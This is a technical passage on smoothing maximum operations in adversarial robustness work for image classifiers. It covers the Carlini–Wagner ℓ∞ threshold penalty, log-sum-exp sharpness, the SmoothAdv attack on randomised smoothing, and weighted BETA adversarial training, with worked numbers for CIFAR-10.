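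Their solution was to replace the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ_i (δ_i − τ)⁺

The printed formula lacks an absolute value around δ_i, so it doesn't penalize negative changes. The threshold τ starts at 1. After each round, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 if all changes are below it, and otherwise stops. Each round starts from the previous solution. Reaching a distance of 0.013, the average reported for CIFAR-10, takes about 41 rounds.

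Log-sum-exp would be another way to smooth the distance. Each absolute change is the larger of δ_i and −δ_i, so for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, ‖δ‖∞ is a maximum over 6,144 signed changes. These all have the same unit, so their scales match. The smooth version exceeds the true distance by at most log(6,144)/β, or 8.72/β. Keeping this error below 0.003, about three quarters of a colour level, requires

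β = 8.72/0.003 ≈ 2,900

All 6,144 terms tie only when the image hasn't changed. But if every value has moved by the same amount, as after a sign step, 3,072 terms tie and β still has to be about 2,700.

A β this high leaves little smoothing. A change one colour level below the largest gets less than 1/80,000 of the largest change's weight. Under the earlier rule of thumb, β should be at most one over the change in a single step, which is 255 for steps of one colour level. With β at 255, the error could reach 0.034, more than twice the average distance the attack is meant to measure.

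The next table compares the slopes for three changes, with τ at 0.018.

| | Change of 0.020 | Change of 0.019 | Change of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 2,900 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 255 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Penalty above τ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The threshold penalty pushes down both large changes equally and has no effect on the small one. It suits this problem better than log-sum-exp because its accuracy depends on how finely τ decreases and not on the number of pixels, but it takes many rounds. Log-sum-exp would also need the usual subtraction of the largest term, because at β = 2,900 the plain exponential overflows in single precision for any change above 0.0306.

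The improvement over simpler attacks was small. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, Carlini and Wagner's attack found an average distance of 0.013, compared with 0.014 for repeated sign steps. With the hardest target for each image, the distances were 0.019 and 0.023 respectively. With the easiest target, repeated sign steps did better, at 0.0078 compared with 0.0092.

### Majority votes over noisy copies

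Randomised smoothing is a defence that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the class with the most votes. (The name refers to averaging over noise, not log-sum-exp.) If the vote is clear enough, the defender can prove that no change below a certain ℓ2 size alters the result.

An attacker wants to lower the true class's share of the votes. Each noisy copy of the input contributes 1 if the true class has the largest logit and 0 otherwise, so a vote has no useful gradient. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) replaces each vote with the true class's softmax probability at sharpness β. Softmax is the gradient of log-sum-exp, just as the one-hot vote is the gradient of the maximum logit, so this is the earlier smoothing applied to the gradient. The logits come from a single copy,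 so they share a scale, and every softened vote lies between 0 and 1.

The SmoothAdv attack uses β = 1, at which the softened vote can disagree with the real one. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class has probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 on three noisy copies. It wins the real vote by two to one, but its average probability is only 0.38, so the attack appears to have succeeded. At β = 10, the probabilities become 0.88, 0.88 and almost 0, and their average of 0.59 agrees with the real vote.

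A high β makes the gradient harder to use. With two classes, a softened vote p has slope βp(1 − p) with respect to the lead. At β = 1, a copy with a lead of 0.1 logits has 2.4 times the slope of a copy with a lead of 2. At β = 10, it has about 95 million times the slope, so only copies very close to the decision boundary affect the step. An attack that draws a few dozen copies may have hardly any that close.

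Salman and colleagues expect the same trade-off. As β grows, the best solution should improve, but the optimisation becomes increasingly ill-behaved. They leave open whether another β would give stronger attacks.

A second smoothing is hidden in where SmoothAdv takes the logarithm. With copies i = 1, …, n and true-class probabilities p_i, it maximises

−log( (1/n) Σ p_i )

The cross-entropy of copy i is ℓ_i = −log p_i, so p_i = exp(−ℓ_i). The objective is therefore a smooth minimum of the copies' cross-entropies at sharpness 1, plus the constant log n. Its gradient weights each copy in proportion to p_i. In the example above, the two copies whose prediction is still the true class get 48% of the weight each, and the copy on which the attack has already succeeded gets 4%.

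Averaging the cross-entropies instead, with the logarithm inside the sum, would give each copy a weight of one third. The attack could then keep raising the loss on a copy that is already misclassified without gaining another vote. Salman and colleagues report that earlier attacks of this kind were not effective, and consider the position of the logarithm crucial.

The number of noisy copies also matters. With one copy per step, SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD on the underlying network. It improved as the number rose to 128, but not noticeably beyond that. Salman and colleagues also tried estimating the gradient from hard votes, without a softmax, by multiplying each copy's vote by its noise and averaging the results. This estimate is unbiased, but the attack was quite weak, probably because the estimate varies too much from sample to sample.

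Later work has varied the temperature mainly on the defender's side. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) defines the softened classifier with a general β in describing two training methods, SmoothAdv and MACER. MACER maximises the certified distance without running an attack. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats the temperature as a setting to choose when certifying a classifier.

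*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) varied the temperature of a noise-averaging defence from 0.0001 to 10 and found that higher values lowered both clean and robust accuracy. But that defence applies the softmax after averaging the network's outputs, so its temperature doesn't soften individual votes. An attacker can't use any of these results to choose β.

Sometimes the defence determines β. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) distinguishes classifiers that average hard votes from those that average probabilities. If the deployed classifier averages softmax probabilities at a known temperature, an attack at the same temperature targets the exact decision rule. Against hard votes, an evaluator can try several values of β and compare the resulting vote shares on fresh noise.

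### Weighting perturbations during training

Ordinary BETA training updates the model only on the perturbation with the largest gap. With ten classes, the other eight go to waste. Robey and colleagues propose a smooth version that uses them all. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Start a separate copy x_j of the image at a random point in the ball for each rival j.
2. Raise the gap m_j(x_j) of each copy with projected gradient steps.
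3. Give each copy the weight w_j = exp(β m_j(x_j)) / Σ_k exp(β m_k(x_k)).
4. Update the model to reduce Σ_j w_j CE(x_j), the weighted cross-entropy of the copies.

The terms are logit gaps from the same model, so their scales match, although each comes from a different input. If the three largest gaps are 0.5, 0.4 and −2.0 and the others are negligible, the weights are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04 at β = 1, and 0.73, 0.27 and 0 at β = 10. A very high β gives ordinary BETA training. A β near zero makes the model learn equally from every copy, including those aimed at classes it would never confuse with the true one.

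The weights depend on the model's parameters, and the published algorithm doesn't specify whether the update should differentiate them. Doing so adds the following term to the gradient, where C is the weighted average of the cross-entropies:

β Σ_j w_j ( CE(x_j) − C ) ∇m_j(x_j)

For a copy whose cross-entropy is below average, the bracket is negative, so reducing the objective raises that rival's gap. The Boltzmann-weighted average has the same flaw. Code should therefore treat the weights as constants. This also fits the derivation by Robey and colleagues, in which the weights, like the perturbations, are part of the attacker's solution.

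Smoothing doesn't change the number of attack gradients, but training takes a little more computation because, with ten classes, each update uses nine copies of an image instead of one.

Robey and colleagues report no experiment with the smooth version and recommend no value for β. They report training results only for ordinary BETA, with 5, 10 and 20 attack steps. Going from 5 steps to 20 raised accuracy under APGD from 41.44% to 45.27% at the best checkpoint but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.02% to 82.11%. A fair test of smoothing should therefore keep the number of steps fixed and compare both accuracies. It should also look for an improvement at the best checkpoint, because ordinary BETA training lost at most 0.42 points under APGD between its best and last checkpoints, so there is little late decline for smoothing to prevent.
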